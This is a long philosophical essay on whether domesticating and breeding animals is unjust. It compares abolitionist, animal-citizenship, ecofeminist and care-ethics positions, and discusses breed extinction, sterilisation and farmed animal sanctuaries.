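Francione thinks that calling animals citizens only gives their use a better name, since people would still create them to serve. The college gives him some support, because it described Bill and Lou as members of a community of "care and respect" while it planned to turn them into hamburgers. Kymlicka and Donaldson themselves fear that people will rigorously enforce animals' duties of civility and contribution but find excuses to withhold health care and political representation.

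They answer that using someone is compatible with respecting her if the terms are fair, as when one person hires another. The difference between fair use and exploitation should show when an animal refuses to work. If a sheep will not graze around the solar panels, a fair employer finds her other work or lets her do nothing, and still provides shelter and veterinary care, whereas an exploiter sells her. But this makes their phrase "duty of contribution" misleading, since a sheep who may decline every task has no such duty. Dropping the duty would answer much of Francione's complaint without weakening the theory much.

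Fair terms of work do not answer his objection to creating animals for our purposes, because nobody can offer terms to an animal who does not exist yet. To meet it, Donaldson and Kymlicka would have to forbid breeding animals for work, just as they would have to forbid breeding hens for their eggs.

### Whether membership makes the power legitimate

Even fair and generous representatives of animal citizens would control where an animal lives, what she eats and whether she has young. Under Healey and Pepper's Source Constraint, membership cannot justify this power if humans are to blame for the animals' needs, and Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves say that humans wrongly made these animals dependent. It would be odd if a society that wrongly brought a group under its control gained the right to govern the group because its members now live there.

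In the interview with Meijer, Donaldson rejects the idea that legitimate government requires a contract among equals who can justify laws to one another. She argues that this test leaves those who cannot reason this way under the rule of those who can. She ties legitimacy instead to trust, belonging, allegiance, willing participation and the renunciation of violence. By this standard, however their relationship began, humans could come to govern a flock of sheep legitimately if the sheep accepted the arrangement and helped shape it.

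Allegiance is weak evidence in animals bred for docility, though. Donaldson and Kymlicka welcome the trust in humans that domestication has strengthened, because it makes shared politics possible, but a dog's devotion would be stronger evidence if she could leave. They give domesticated animals a right of exit but admit that most could not use it safely any time soon. Until they can, the best evidence will come from partial exits, such as an open gate to a large pasture where horses can find food and shelter without going near people.

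The dispute makes little practical difference for animals alive today. Someone must feed them, and citizenship sets out a way to do so that respects their wishes more than owners now have to. The dispute does matter for animals not yet bred, since Healey and Pepper would say that breeding another puppy needlessly gives people power over another animal.

Much then depends on who decides that an animal will be born. If a flock of sheep roams a valley and mates freely, people no longer choose to create each lamb, so they are less clearly to blame for its needs. But a flock with no predators can double within a few years, and eventually someone must fence off the rams or give the ewes contraceptives. Donaldson and Kymlicka's limits on reproduction would permit this if there were more lambs than anyone could look after. People would then have a great deal of power over an intimate part of a sheep's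 life, but they would be using it to prevent new dependents, and Healey and Pepper object mainly to creating them.

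## Ecofeminist and care-ethics judgements on domestication

Philosophers first developed the ideas of rights, contracts and citizenship for adults who could speak for themselves, and have had to adapt them to animals such as hens. Some feminist philosophers think we should start instead by asking how people came to see hens as things to use, and what a particular hen needs from the person who looks after her.

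### Two starting points

Warren stresses in *Warren's Introduction to EcoFeminism* that there is no single ecofeminism, just as there is no single feminism, but ecofeminists share the claim that the subordination of women, animals and nature follows the same logic. Western thinkers ranked reason above emotion, mind above body and culture above nature, and identified themselves with the higher side of each pair. Calling women emotional, or colonized people animal-like, then seemed to justify ruling them, but only because everyone already assumed that animals were there to be ruled.

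Care ethics grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982), which argued that theories of moral development had overlooked people who think in terms of relationships and responsibilities. Feminists have also challenged the assumption, common among philosophers, that the ideal moral judge is impartial and detached, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Environmental Philosophy*. Care ethicists hold that duties arise within relationships, not only from rights. If our hen starts limping, her keeper should look at her foot because she is in his charge, and he doesn't first have to settle whether hens have a right to medical care.

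The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Someone who objects to hierarchy may think people should stop keeping animals, while a care ethicist may think people should pay closer attention to them.

### Plumwood on reducing animals to their use

In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood gave an influential account of the shared logic. *Val Plumwood's contribution to intersectional veganism* (Twine, 2024) quotes her view that a dualism results from "a certain kind of denied dependency on a subordinated other". In a dualism, one side rules the other, depends on it, and denies that dependence. Plumwood identified five features of dualism, all of which are easy to find on an egg farm.

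| Feature | What the ruling side does | On an egg farm |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounding | Denies what the other side contributes | People credit the company with producing the eggs |
| Radical exclusion | Turns a difference into a gulf | Hens have no language, so their calls don't matter |
| Incorporation | Defines the other side by comparison with itself | A hen is a creature without reason |
| Instrumentalism | Denies that the other side has ends of its own | A hen is a device for turning feed into eggs |
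| Homogenization | Ignores differences within the other side | One hen is much like another |

Plumwood (2011), in *'Babe'*, an essay on a film about a talking pig, argues that conceiving of a communicative being "reductively as body" is unjust because it represents the being as less than it is and assumes that a higher group may treat it as a resource. *Babe: The Tale of the Speaking Meat - Part II* also criticizes the division of animals into pets and meat, which lets a family pamper a spaniel and eat a pig without asking how the two animals differ.

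Plumwood did not want to ban all use of animals, because using someone doesn't have to mean reducing him to his use. We use plumbers, and most of us can still see that a plumber has a life of his own. In *Animals and ecology*, she calls the view that people must abstain from all such use "Ontological Veganism", and objects that it sets human life apart from ecology. Her alternative, "Ecological Animalism", places humans and animals in the same ecological world, where creatures eat one another. She would end factory farming, but her theory allows some breeding, use and killing.

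Twine admires Plumwood's work on dualism but thinks she was unfair to vegans. He argues that herbivores are as much a part of nature as predators, and that a vegan can happily accept being eaten, for example by having her body composted. Plumwood also feared that vegans would impose their diet on indigenous peoples, but Twine says none of her opponents had proposed this.

Her objection to reduction has another difficulty. Suppose a farmer knows each of his hens, admires them, considers himself part of the same food web, and kills them when they stop laying. He doesn't reduce them to egg machines, yet each hen loses as many good years as she would if he did. Plumwood explains very well how people come to find slaughter unremarkable. But a practice that people accept for a bad reason could still be defended with a better one, so her analysis does not show that domestication is inherently unjust.

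The sociologist Corey Lee Wrenn thinks domestication is inherently unjust. In *Can We "Have Our Cow and Eat Her, Too?"*, written after a debate with Josh Milburn, she calls it "the worst kind of violence" because it controls animals' minds and bodies. She compares Milburn's proposal to give animals labour rights to the deal patriarchal societies offered women, who would get food and shelter in return for staying at home, working hard and obeying. That deal left women dependent and more exposed to male violence.

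The comparison is fair about who wrote the terms. But most feminists responded by demanding better terms and the freedom to leave, and few concluded that women and men should stop living together. Wrenn would do better to stress that a hen can't leave. She also points out that hens die of reproductive disease however kind their keepers are. This is a strong reason to stop breeding high-output strains, but not to stop breeding hens altogether.

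### Callicott's living artefacts and Davis's hens

Some critics of human mastery over nature have not sympathized with farm animals. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott follows Aldo Leopold's "land ethic", which judges what people do by its effect on whole communities of plants and animals. *Thinking Like a Chicken* (Davis, 1995) quotes his 1980 description of farm animals as human creations, bred to "docility, tractability, stupidity, and dependency". He thought enslaved people and caged wild animals kept an autonomy that cows and chickens lacked, so it was meaningless to speak of liberating a chicken. In his view, complaining that factory farms frustrate a chicken's natural behaviour was almost like speaking of the natural behaviour of tables and chairs.

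Karen Davis, who founded the campaign group United Poultry Concerns, lived on a property whose owner raised about a hundred chickens each summer for slaughter. One August she found the shed empty except for a lame hen, whom she named Viva. Viva could hardly walk but steadied herself by spreading her wings until the feather tips touched the floor. After one failed trip from the rug onto bare floorboards, she avoided bare floors. Davis had recently read an essay in which Carl Sagan described chickens as very poor at learning to avoid harm.

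Viva is only one hen, but Davis also cites better evidence. When people released domestic chickens on islands off Queensland and the west coast of Scotland, the birds behaved much like jungle fowl. Researchers watched the Scottish birds form small groups, forage by day and return to roost at dusk. The hens hid their nests and defended their chicks. A vet who took in former battery hens reported that they too began scratching and dust-bathing once they had adjusted.

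This refutes the comparison with furniture, because a chair can't resume the behaviour of the tree it was made from. It doesn't show that every domestic bird could live without people. Tulip, another hen Davis rescued, died after a year from the kind of heart attack common in chickens bred for meat. Selective breeding seems to have damaged such birds' bodies more than their range of behaviour.

Davis's second reply would work even if Callicott were right about the facts. If breeders have made hens dull and dependent, people owe them "more, not less", because people did this to them. This is a convincing account of what we owe existing hens, but it leaves open whether anyone should breed more.

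She also suspects that contempt for tame animals is related to contempt for women. The whalers in *Moby Dick* revere the whale they hunt, while the boys in *Lord of the Flies* find the nursing sow disgusting. In *Are Feminists Right to Resist Comparison with the Females of Other Species?*, she says that Callicott's description resembles a stereotypical Victorian man's view of women. Victorian men could find plenty of apparently docile wives to support that view, because they saw women mostly under conditions that rewarded docility. Anyone who had seen hens only in cages would misjudge them in a similar way.

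Callicott came to regret the essay, and in *'Back Together Again' Again*, Callicott (1998) repudiates many of its conclusions, although he still distinguishes concern for individual animals from concern for species and ecosystems. In *Enlarging the Ethical Imperative*, Callicott (2023) defends "mixed communities", the philosopher Mary Midgley's term for societies that people and domesticated animals formed by responding to one another's social signals. He would allow people to keep breeding, using and killing animals on small, humane farms, under an implicit contract that industrial farming has betrayed.

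Davis had already rejected the contract. She found it suspicious that writers who elsewhere denied these animals any autonomy attributed it to them when the contract required their consent. She opposes using chickens for food as well as killing them.

### Listening to animals

Josephine Donovan, a literary scholar, argued in "Animal Rights and Feminist Theory" (1990) that we should not kill, eat or exploit animals because they do not want us to, and we know it. She later described her approach as a dialogue. In this dialogue, the farmer should treat a cow's bellowing for her calf as an answer to what he has done. Donovan therefore condemns slaughter and factory farming without first proving that cows have rights.

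Carol Adams, in *The Sexual Politics of Meat* (1990), examined how people avoid hearing such answers. Words like "pork" make the pig an "absent referent", an individual diners no longer have to think about. Adams calls milk and eggs "feminized protein" because farms get them by controlling females' reproduction, so she objects to this use of animals as well as to killing them. In a passage that Davis quotes, Adams and Marjorie Procter-Smith wrote that the voiceless can tell us a truth that no expert can.

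Lori Gruen is more worried about misreading animals. In *Entangled Empathy* (2015), she asks carers to move back and forth between their own point of view and the animal's, and to notice where the two differ. A person who hates mud should not assume that a pig does. Gruen opposes killing animals for food when people have alternatives, but she does not think we should withdraw from animals altogether. We are already in relationships with them, and she wants us to improve those relationships.

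These writers cannot ask a hen before she exists whether she should be hatched, so they have to judge from similar hens. A heavy meat chicken's limp is evidence against hatching more birds with her build, but a contented hen in a garden shows only that a hen can live well there.

### Haraway's working dogs

Donna Haraway, who writes about science and feminism, judges breeding and work more favourably. She trained her Australian shepherd, Cayenne, to run agility courses, and in *When Species Meet* (2008) she describes the training as a skill the two had to learn together. In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), she had objected to treating dogs as furry children because this ignores what a dog is and can do. In her view, good training is a way of paying attention to the dog. Haraway also admires breeders who speak openly about inherited diseases in their dogs and try to eliminate the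 diseases.

Haraway does not think people can live without killing, so she replaces the commandment against killing with one against making others "killable". She means that people should not treat any class of creatures as ones they can kill without having to answer for it. Rudy (2012), in *Locavores Feminism and the Question of Meat*, draws on Haraway and Plumwood to endorse local meat with qualifications. She argues that people can raise animals well and that "killing well" is possible, and from some perspectives necessary.

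But if a killing needs a justification, the justification has to be a good one. A vet who puts down a suffering dog can give one, and so perhaps can someone who has nothing else to eat. A farmer who kills a healthy pig with care and sorrow still has to explain why people could not have eaten plants instead. Haraway's rule excludes thoughtless killing, but Rudy needs a further argument to show that thoughtful killing for meat is permissible.

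### Noddings and animals nobody knows

The philosopher of education Nel Noddings went further than the others in tying duties to relationships. In *Caring* (1984), she argued that our obligation to care for someone depends on whether we have, or could have, a relation with them, and on whether they can respond in ways that let the relation grow. In her view, a person who takes in a cat acquires duties to it. She felt no such relation to a rat, and though she would not torture one, she would shoot it cleanly. She saw no general duty to stop eating animals, but thought that someone who has befriended a particular pig should not eat it.

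This permits people to breed, use and kill animals they do not know. Oddly, someone who keeps six hens and knows each one owes them a great deal, while a company with 30,000 birds in a shed may owe them hardly anything. The company could even limit its duties by making sure that nobody got to know the birds.

Care ethicists can avoid this by treating custody as a relation in its own right. Someone who shuts a hen in takes responsibility for her needs, even if he never learns to recognize her, because she can no longer look for food or shelter elsewhere. If he has too many birds to look after properly, he must hire more people or keep fewer birds.

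### Affection and control

The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan doubted that affection offers much protection. In *Dominance and Affection* (1984), he argued that dominance without affection produces a victim, and dominance with affection produces "the pet". Cudworth (2024), in *Companions, Captives, Kin*, explains that Tuan's pets include bonsai trees, goldfish, court fools, slaves, and Pekinese dogs bred to have bulging eyes. In each case, a powerful person reshapes something for his own pleasure and then indulges it. Tuan points to what people have already done to a dog in breeding her, while Pettit worries about what even a devoted owner could still do to her.

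Cudworth accepts that people dominate pets but thinks Tuan treats very different relationships as the same. Unlike a bonsai with stunted roots, a Pekinese who struggles to breathe suffers from her shape. Households also differ. In her own research in London and Leicestershire, Cudworth found close, caring relationships between people and dogs, and owners who worried about leaving their dogs alone while they worked. She considers abolishing all use of animals "impossible and illusory", and undesirable where such relationships are possible. But she wants radical changes to pet keeping, and asks whether the law should treat pets as property and whether people should keep some species at all.

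Her study covered only households where people tended to think highly of their animals, so it shows what is possible more than what is usual. She also cites a Kennel Club finding that one in five British owners did not walk their dogs daily, and a Tennessee study in which only 36% of owners walked their dogs at all, though many of those who didn't would no doubt say they loved their animals.

A carer therefore has to justify each restriction by the animal's needs or the safety of others, and remove it when he can't. Canavan opens her book with a household that comes close to this standard. Her cat, Gustav, comes in through the window when he likes, sometimes stays with neighbours, and could choose any day not to come back. She builds her account of interspecies freedom on recognizing animals, accepting that we depend on one another, and giving animals more scope to act.

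Gustav shows that custody can be affectionate without being close confinement, but he is an unusually easy case. According to Cudworth, cats have mostly chosen their own mates throughout their history, so people have shaped them much less than dogs, and British dogs are no longer allowed to roam the streets. Gustav's freedom is also bad for other animals, since the birds in Canavan's garden dive into the hedge when he approaches.

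### Mishearing an animal bred to please

Listening to an animal is less reliable when people have bred it to please them. Wrenn writes that dogs will lick the hand of an experimenter who is cutting them open. If so, a lick is very poor evidence that a dog accepts what people are doing to him.

Owners can also mistake an objection for a fault. Cudworth describes Mariam Motamedi-Fraser's argument that scientists have told a story in which dogs naturally belong with humans. People who believe this story expect every dog to bond with humans, and think something is wrong with a dog who doesn't. Motamedi-Fraser suggests that dogs' so-called problem behaviours are often "objections to their living conditions". Cudworth cites estimates that between 72 and 85% of dogs have behavioural problems. Some of those dogs may be ill or frightened of fireworks, but a dog who chews the door whenever his owner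 leaves for work may well be objecting to being alone all day.

People who sympathize with an animal can also misinterpret her. Davis wrote a speech in which a battery hen says she wishes she were dead. A journal referee called the piece "lopsided anthropomorphism", and he had a point about that line, because a hen probably has no concept of death. But Davis's hen also describes going through the motions of dust-bathing on bare wire. Real caged hens do this even though there is no dust and nobody rewards them for it, which is good evidence of what they lack.

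Behaviour not aimed at people is generally better evidence than behaviour that is. This makes the hen easier to understand than a spaniel in one respect, since breeders selected her for eggs rather than charm. With the spaniel, it would help to film him when he is alone, let him choose between going out and staying in, and have someone other than his owner interpret the results.

The political theorist Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), lists four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Together they make a usable standard for custody. If the hen limps, her keeper must notice, accept that it is his job to help, and know how to treat her foot or find someone who does. Responsiveness requires him to watch how she takes the treatment and change it if it frightens her more than it helps. By the same standard, he may shut her in at night to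 protect her from foxes, but not all day to save himself trouble. He may not kill her when she stops laying, because her death would meet no need of hers.

Tronto's standard also gives him a reason not to hatch birds whose needs nobody could meet, such as chickens whose hearts are likely to fail however well he cares for them. The standard does not settle whether he should hatch a sturdy bird, because care is a response to a need, and a hen who does not exist has none.

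## Whether ending the breeding of domesticated animals would itself be wrong

Many people who dislike farming are still appalled at the idea of a world without hens, cows or dogs, even though a hen who is never hatched cannot be neglected. Some object to losing the breeds or the species. Some think it cruel to stop living animals from mating and raising young. Others would miss a way of life that humans and animals have shared for thousands of years. A gentle phase-out might answer one of these objections but not the others.

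### What disappears with a breed

A breed is a population within a species whose distinctive traits people maintain by choosing which animals mate. White Park cattle, which have pale coats and black muzzles, are one of Britain's oldest breeds, and by the 1960s only four herds remained. FarmingUK's *One of Britain's oldest cattle breeds faces renewed survival threat* reports that the Rare Breeds Survival Trust moved them to its highest-risk category after calf registrations fell by 36.3% between 2022 and 2025. The Trust's chief executive calls them an irreplaceable part of the country's heritage.

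Heritage is a reason to keep breeding White Park cattle only if breeding them is otherwise acceptable. If farmers stopped breeding them and the last cow died of old age, nobody would have killed her, and she would not have minded being the last, since a cow may know her companions but has no idea of her breed. The people who admire these cattle would lose something. European music likewise lost the castrato voice when people stopped castrating boys to produce it, and although that loss was real, it was not a reason to continue the practice.

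Breeds are already dying out for reasons unrelated to abolitionism. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) listed 8,811 breeds in its world register in June 2024, according to its *Status and Trends of Animal Genetic Resources* (2024). Of these, 666 were extinct, including 166 breeds of cattle, and another 2,323, or 26% of the total, were at risk. The status of about 52% was unknown because there were no recent enough figures. FAO's *Indicator 2.5.2* gives higher percentages for 2025 because it leaves out breeds of unknown status. It classes as at risk 63% of local breeds, meaning those reported in only one country, and 49% of breeds reported in several.

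Most breeds whose status is known are at risk of extinction in Europe, North America and the Southwest Pacific, the regions where a few highly specialized breeds dominate farming. So anyone who opposes abolition to save White Park cattle probably has reason to object to modern beef and dairy farming too.

Some conservationists want people to buy meat from rare breeds so that farmers will keep them. Chang and Corman, in *Colonialism, Domestication, & Extinction*, quote one from the Livestock Conservancy, an American charity: "You need to eat them to save them". This may well preserve the breed, but it does not save the pigs whom people eat.

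FAO's *Webinar recordings* (2025) compares the genetic differences between breeds to insurance, because they help a species cope with new diseases and a changing climate. Much of this insurance protects farming. FAO records from August 2025 link 6,045 national breed populations with meat and 1,933 with milk, but only 383 with herding and 103 with guarding. A society that had given up meat and milk would have much less to insure. Genetic diversity would matter more to a society that kept a few hundred cattle as citizens, and it would benefit the cattle themselves, because small herds become inbred and inbreeding can make calves ill.

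Losing a species seems worse than losing a breed, and some people think a species has value in itself. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that whatever is good must be good for some creature, and a species is not a creature. Those who disagree with her could still preserve the value of cattle as a species by keeping a few thousand of them, so that value would give them no reason to keep the enormous herds that people now breed for food.

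In his essay for the Abolitionist Approach, Francione says that even if biological diversity required domestication, this would not make domestication acceptable. That seems right, for the same reason as with the castrati. He also denies that diversity requires domestication, since people created these animals by selective breeding and confinement, and would do better to protect their wild relatives. But cattle have no wild ancestor left to protect, because the aurochs is extinct. White Parks also graze nature reserves, where plants and insects might suffer if the breed died out and nobody found another grazer.

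### What sterilisation takes from an animal

People could end many farm breeds without operating on any animals, because hatcheries could switch off their incubators and dairy farmers could stop inseminating cows. But dogs, cats and pastured sheep would keep mating unless people prevented them.

Donaldson and Kymlicka, who give animal citizens a limited right to reproduce, object to universal sterilisation. They point out that humans would find strict control of their own reproduction outrageous. Martha Nussbaum also objects to coercive sterilisation. In *Justice for Animals* (2023) she argues that justice requires giving each animal a decent chance to live a life characteristic of its species, and for most mammals and birds that includes mating and raising young.

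Francione denies that animals have any right to reproduce. He argues that if they did, people would have to let every domesticated species multiply indefinitely. But a right to reproduce can have limits, as it does in Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory.

Healey and Pepper make a better reply, that keeping pets also requires people to control breeding. Owners who let all their dogs mate freely would soon run out of homes for the puppies. Clare Palmer, in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?* (2013), observes that Donaldson and Kymlicka allow so much control over cats' breeding that they come close to the abolitionists they criticize. Donaldson and Kymlicka could answer that limiting births is different from forbidding them. The two do differ for the species, but a spayed cat loses just as much whether or not other cats are allowed to breed.

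It is hard to tell how much an animal loses when people sterilise her. The operation hurts and carries some risk. She may also have an interest in sex, company and raising young, and people can protect some of these interests while preventing births. A dog who has had a vasectomy still produces sex hormones and can go on mating, whereas castration removes much of a dog's desire to mate. No method of preventing births can protect the interest in raising young. A mother dog plainly cares about her puppies, but this doesn't show that a dog who has never had puppies misses having them.

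### Albersmeier's defence of extinction

The philosopher Frauke Albersmeier (2014), in *In Defence of Extinctionism*, accepts much of Donaldson and Kymlicka's political theory but thinks it can include extinction for the animals who depend most on people. She doesn't rely on Francione's claims about what is natural. She worries that a dog can't report a cruel owner, and that even a devoted owner has to guess what the dog wants. Citizenship would bring inspectors and representatives, but they would also have to guess what the dog wants.

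She concludes that people must either make one large paternalistic decision for the dogs now alive, by preventing them from having puppies, or keep making uncertain ones for every later generation. If preventing the puppies is a mistake, it harms only the dogs who wanted them, whereas mistakenly letting dogs breed may harm their descendants for as long as there are any.

However, people can correct only the second mistake. A society can stop breeding dogs if it finds that it can't look after them properly, but it can't bring them back once they have died out. This matters especially for Albersmeier's more modest fallback position, a "provisory" extinctionism on which people should prevent births while they cannot protect the young. She thinks the case for it weakens as citizenship succeeds, but accepts that the animals may die out first. A pause in breeding that outlasts the fertile years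 of the youngest dogs is permanent, unless somebody has frozen sperm, eggs or embryos. Only seven of the 666 extinct breeds on the register have enough stored material that scientists might be able to recreate them. A small breeding population would keep the choice open, but it would expose some puppies to the risk of neglect.

Albersmeier also suggests that dogs might agree with her if they understood the risk. She compares them with people in a refugee camp who decide not to have children there. We can advise the refugees, she says, but a dog can't take advice, so we have to act on the advice we would give. But refugees often hope to have children later, in a safer place. And a dog who understood her situation might be happy with her own life and want the same for her puppies. Since nobody can know which the dog would choose, the dog's imagined agreement adds little to the fact that some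 puppies will suffer.

Her argument about what parents can claim is more convincing. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that animal citizens have a right to have society care for their offspring. She replies that people owe that care to the puppy, not to its mother. If so, a community that prevents a pregnancy has not refused care to anyone. As long as shelters kill healthy dogs because nobody will take them, any home that goes to a breeder's puppy might have gone to a shelter dog. That is a good reason to stop most commercial dog breeding now, even for someone who hopes there will always be dogs.

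### Phasing out the dogs of one island

Suppose an island has 12,000 dogs, half of them female. All have owners and live for exactly twelve years, and litters average five puppies. Each year 1,000 dogs die and breeders supply 1,000 puppies. The islanders could stop breeding altogether, or they could allow 200 puppies a year, which would reduce the population to 2,400, and treat those dogs as citizens.

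| | Phase-out | Smaller population under citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies each year | None | 200, from 40 litters |
| Dogs after six years | 6,000, all aged six or over | 7,200 |
| Dogs after twelve years | None | 2,400 |
| Females who ever have a litter, if each has at most one | None | 8 in 100 at first, and later 40 in 100 |

The last row is a problem for the objection that a phase-out denies dogs offspring. Even when the smaller population is stable, 60 of every 100 females never have puppies, because 40 litters supply the 200 puppies needed to replace 100 females and 100 males. Keeping more dogs would not change that proportion, and somebody would have to decide which females could breed. Mares usually have one foal at a time, so in a stable herd each could have about two. The objection is therefore much stronger against phasing out horses than against phasing out dogs.

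To phase out dogs, vets would need to sterilize only one sex. Sterilizing males is simpler, but one missed male could father dozens of litters, while a missed female could have only her own. Vets could leave the oldest dogs alone.

Caring for the last generation would take more planning. In the final year the island would have 1,000 dogs, all over eleven, many arthritic and some with owners too frail to walk them. Breeders would have gone out of business, and young vets would rarely have treated a dog. The islanders would need to set money aside at the start, while many still had dogs, and later bring the surviving dogs together for company. In reality dogs don't all live equally long, so one would eventually be the last. She would have people to look after her, but the phase-out would have harmed her by leaving her no other dog to play with. The puppies who were never conceived would not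 be worse off, because they would not exist, whether or not existence is a benefit.

The smaller population would avoid that loneliness, but the islanders' duties would never end. Albersmeier thinks that enforcing animals' rights properly would mean watching carers in their homes around the clock. She considers a chip that would alert officials when an animal was in pain, thirsty or frightened, but doubts that it could show whether the animal's life was going well. The islanders could instead visit regularly and accept that they would miss some neglect, as societies do with children. If they could not find 2,400 good homes, they should keep fewer dogs.

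### Dogs whom nobody breeds

A phase-out would be far harder on most of the world's streets than on the island. Korsgaard doubts that abolition is feasible, and Donaldson and Kymlicka doubt that people could sterilise every domesticated animal. Most dogs live outside direct human control, so sterilising every pet would still miss them.

But abolitionists may not need to sterilise them all. They object to breeding animals, and nobody breeds street dogs, which could live on refuse near people for centuries without anyone controlling their mating or where they sleep. Some farm animals might also survive without human control. Chang and Corman describe cows in north-western Italy who escaped slaughter, formed a herd in the hills and now enter the villages only after dark. In North Carolina, pigs swam away from flooded farms after Hurricane Floyd and joined feral herds. People could therefore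 stop domesticating dogs, cattle and pigs without making them extinct, though pugs and heavy meat chickens would probably disappear.

The free animals might not live well. Albersmeier cites Germany's main federation of animal shelters, which holds that feral kittens often die of hunger or infection. That may justify sterilising feral cats, but fox cubs also starve, and hardly anyone proposes to sterilise all foxes. Someone who would treat the cats differently has to argue that we are responsible for them because we brought their ancestors into towns.

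### The last two dogs

Even if street dogs survived, people would lose the life they share with animals such as sheepdogs and pet cats. Chang and Corman also fear that wishing to be rid of farmed animals might worsen people's attitudes toward them. They borrow the phrase "ungovernable waste" from the anthropologist Ghassan Hage, who uses it for beings whom others can no longer control for gain and so feel free to exterminate. They don't accuse Francione or Albersmeier of this, and they accept that compassion motivates both. But an environmentalist who thinks of cattle mainly as methane and dung may not care much how the last ones live. This is a good reason to include care for the last generation in any plan, but not to reject every plan.

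The loss to humans matters, but how much depends on whether breeding wrongs the animals. Healey and Pepper hold that only a dog's own interests could justify people's power over him, so an owner's pleasure in the dog's company can't justify it. If they are wrong, and a careful breeder does the puppy no injustice, then wanting a dog's company is a good enough reason to have one.

Francione imagines that only two dogs remain and that all their descendants would have loving homes. He says he "would not hesitate for a second" to let them be the last. Since he has ruled out cruelty and homelessness, he can justify this only by the dogs' dependence and the history of breeding them for submission. He overlooks that the descendants of two dogs would be severely inbred, which alone might be a reason to stop breeding them.

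Suppose two hundred healthy, mostly unrelated dogs are left, and some start to mate without human encouragement. To end the species, Francione would have to separate them or have them sterilised, which means using the kind of power over dogs that he objects to. He could probably do this gently enough to do them little harm, and he would not wrong puppies who never existed. But he has not shown that a neighbour who let a few pairs mate and found good homes for the litters would wrong anyone either.

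## Farmed animal sanctuaries as custody without use

If farmers stopped breeding cows and hens, somebody would have to look after the last ones. Farmed animal sanctuaries already do this on a small scale. They keep rescued farm animals for life without using or selling them, but people still decide where the animals live, what they eat and whether they breed. Sanctuaries therefore provide some evidence on whether custody wrongs an animal when nobody means to profit from her or kill her for food.

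### From rescue to death

Farm Sanctuary, which began the movement in North America, opened in New York State in 1986. By 2015 the United States had at least 50 farmed animal sanctuaries with a public profile, according to Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries*. The animals come from cruelty cases, disasters on large farms, hobby farmers who can no longer care for them, and other sanctuaries that are full. Staff treat newcomers for illness, quarantine them if necessary, and usually house them with their own species.

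Many sanctuary animals have bodies that breeders never meant to last more than a few months. Farm vets mostly learn to keep young animals alive until slaughter, so sanctuaries have had to work out for themselves how to treat old ones. At VINE, a sanctuary in Vermont, some cows arrive with legs that can barely hold them up. Staff gradually increase their exercise until some of them can walk through steep woodland.

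According to Sentient Media, the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries, an accrediting body, holds that a true sanctuary does not breed or trade animals and admits visitors only on guided tours. On a typical tour, visitors see a battery cage or a sow crate, hear how particular animals came to the sanctuary, and then meet them. Most sanctuaries let people touch only the animals who seek contact.

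Residents normally stay until they die, but staff sometimes euthanize them. The anthropologist Elan Abrell spent two years at a pet shelter in Texas, exotic animal sanctuaries in Florida and Hawaii, and a farmed animal sanctuary in New York. His book *Saving Animals* describes euthanasia for animals who are ill, injured or dangerous. Killing an animal because he is dangerous protects others rather than him, so a sanctuary that does it has to show that it could not have kept him safely apart.

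### A few seconds of slaughter

Around 36 accredited organizations keep farm animals, according to Humane World, an American animal charity. Its Black Beauty Ranch in Texas has over 600 animals, about 120 of them from farms. Even if all 36 organizations kept 600 farm animals each, they would hold 21,600. Farms slaughter an estimated 97.6 billion land animals a year, or 21,600 every seven seconds. The count leaves out many small sanctuaries that can't afford to meet the accreditation standards, but even ten times as many organizations of that size would hold only as many animals as farms slaughter in about seventy seconds.

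Sanctuary care is expensive. Unity Farm, which had 60 mammals and 225 birds, gave its average cost as $4,996.85 a year in *Sanctuary Tales Part Four*, a blog interview. The figure seems to be per animal and includes food, vets, wages, housing and land tax. A hen must cost much less than a horse. But even at a tenth of the average, keeping a hen for five years after her last egg, perhaps her 750th, would cost about $2,500. A household that does its own feeding and cleaning would spend far less.

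A sanctuary that can take only one hen in a million does no wrong to the hen it takes, so these figures don't show that sanctuary custody is unjust. But because sanctuaries can house so few animals, most want to influence the public as well as rescue animals. Farm Sanctuary has over 900 animals at two sites and 10,000 visitors a year, according to Faunalytics' *A Farm Sanctuary Tour's Effects On Intentions And Diet Change*. If a few thousand visitors gave up meat, they would spare far more animals than its barns could hold.

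In 2015 Donaldson and Kymlicka pointed out that nobody had tested whether sanctuary visits change what people eat. They cited a poll in which only one in five American vegans and vegetarians had kept to the diet. Faunalytics, a research group, later found that non-vegans who toured a sanctuary were still eating fewer animal products months afterwards, according to the Open Sanctuary Project's *Research Round Up*. Farm Sanctuary commissioned the study, which covered its own tours, and people who choose to visit a sanctuary may already be thinking of eating less meat.

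### Refugees or residents

Donaldson and Kymlicka call the usual model for farmed animal sanctuaries "refuge + advocacy". The animals get safety and care, and they act as "ambassadors" for the billions still on farms. Donaldson and Kymlicka admire what these sanctuaries do for sick animals but have two worries. Few visitors have seen a factory farm, so a red barn with animals in separate fenced fields may remind them of the farms in children's books. The animals also live under rules that people made for them.

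They compare such a sanctuary to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a "total institution", such as an asylum, where many people in the same position live cut off from society under a formal routine. Studies of homeless shelters and care homes find that routines come to suit the staff, and that residents have few ways to challenge them. Kind staff may be slow to notice this because they think of themselves as helpers. Sanctuaries' mission statements promise safety, natural behaviour and freedom from exploitation, but hardly any mention residents' rights or say who represents residents when staff make decisions.

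Strict rules are perhaps excusable in refugee camps and women's shelters because people expect to leave, but a rescued pig will probably spend the rest of her life at the sanctuary. Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore prefer the model of the intentional community, which people join because they want to live in a particular way. Their example is Botton Village in Yorkshire, where about 150 of the 280 residents have intellectual disabilities. The others live there as neighbours, hosts and workmates, not as paid carers. Residents with disabilities have jobs, take part in running the village, and report being very satisfied with their lives.

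An interspecies version would give animals more choice of company, terrain and activity, and people would live there as well as visit. Guy Scotton, in *Duties to Socialise with Domesticated Animals*, argues that people have a duty to spend time with domesticated animals and could fulfil it by taking part in sanctuaries. But Botton is only a partial guide, because its residents can tell a researcher whether they like it there, whereas people living alongside a pig would have to work out whether she does.

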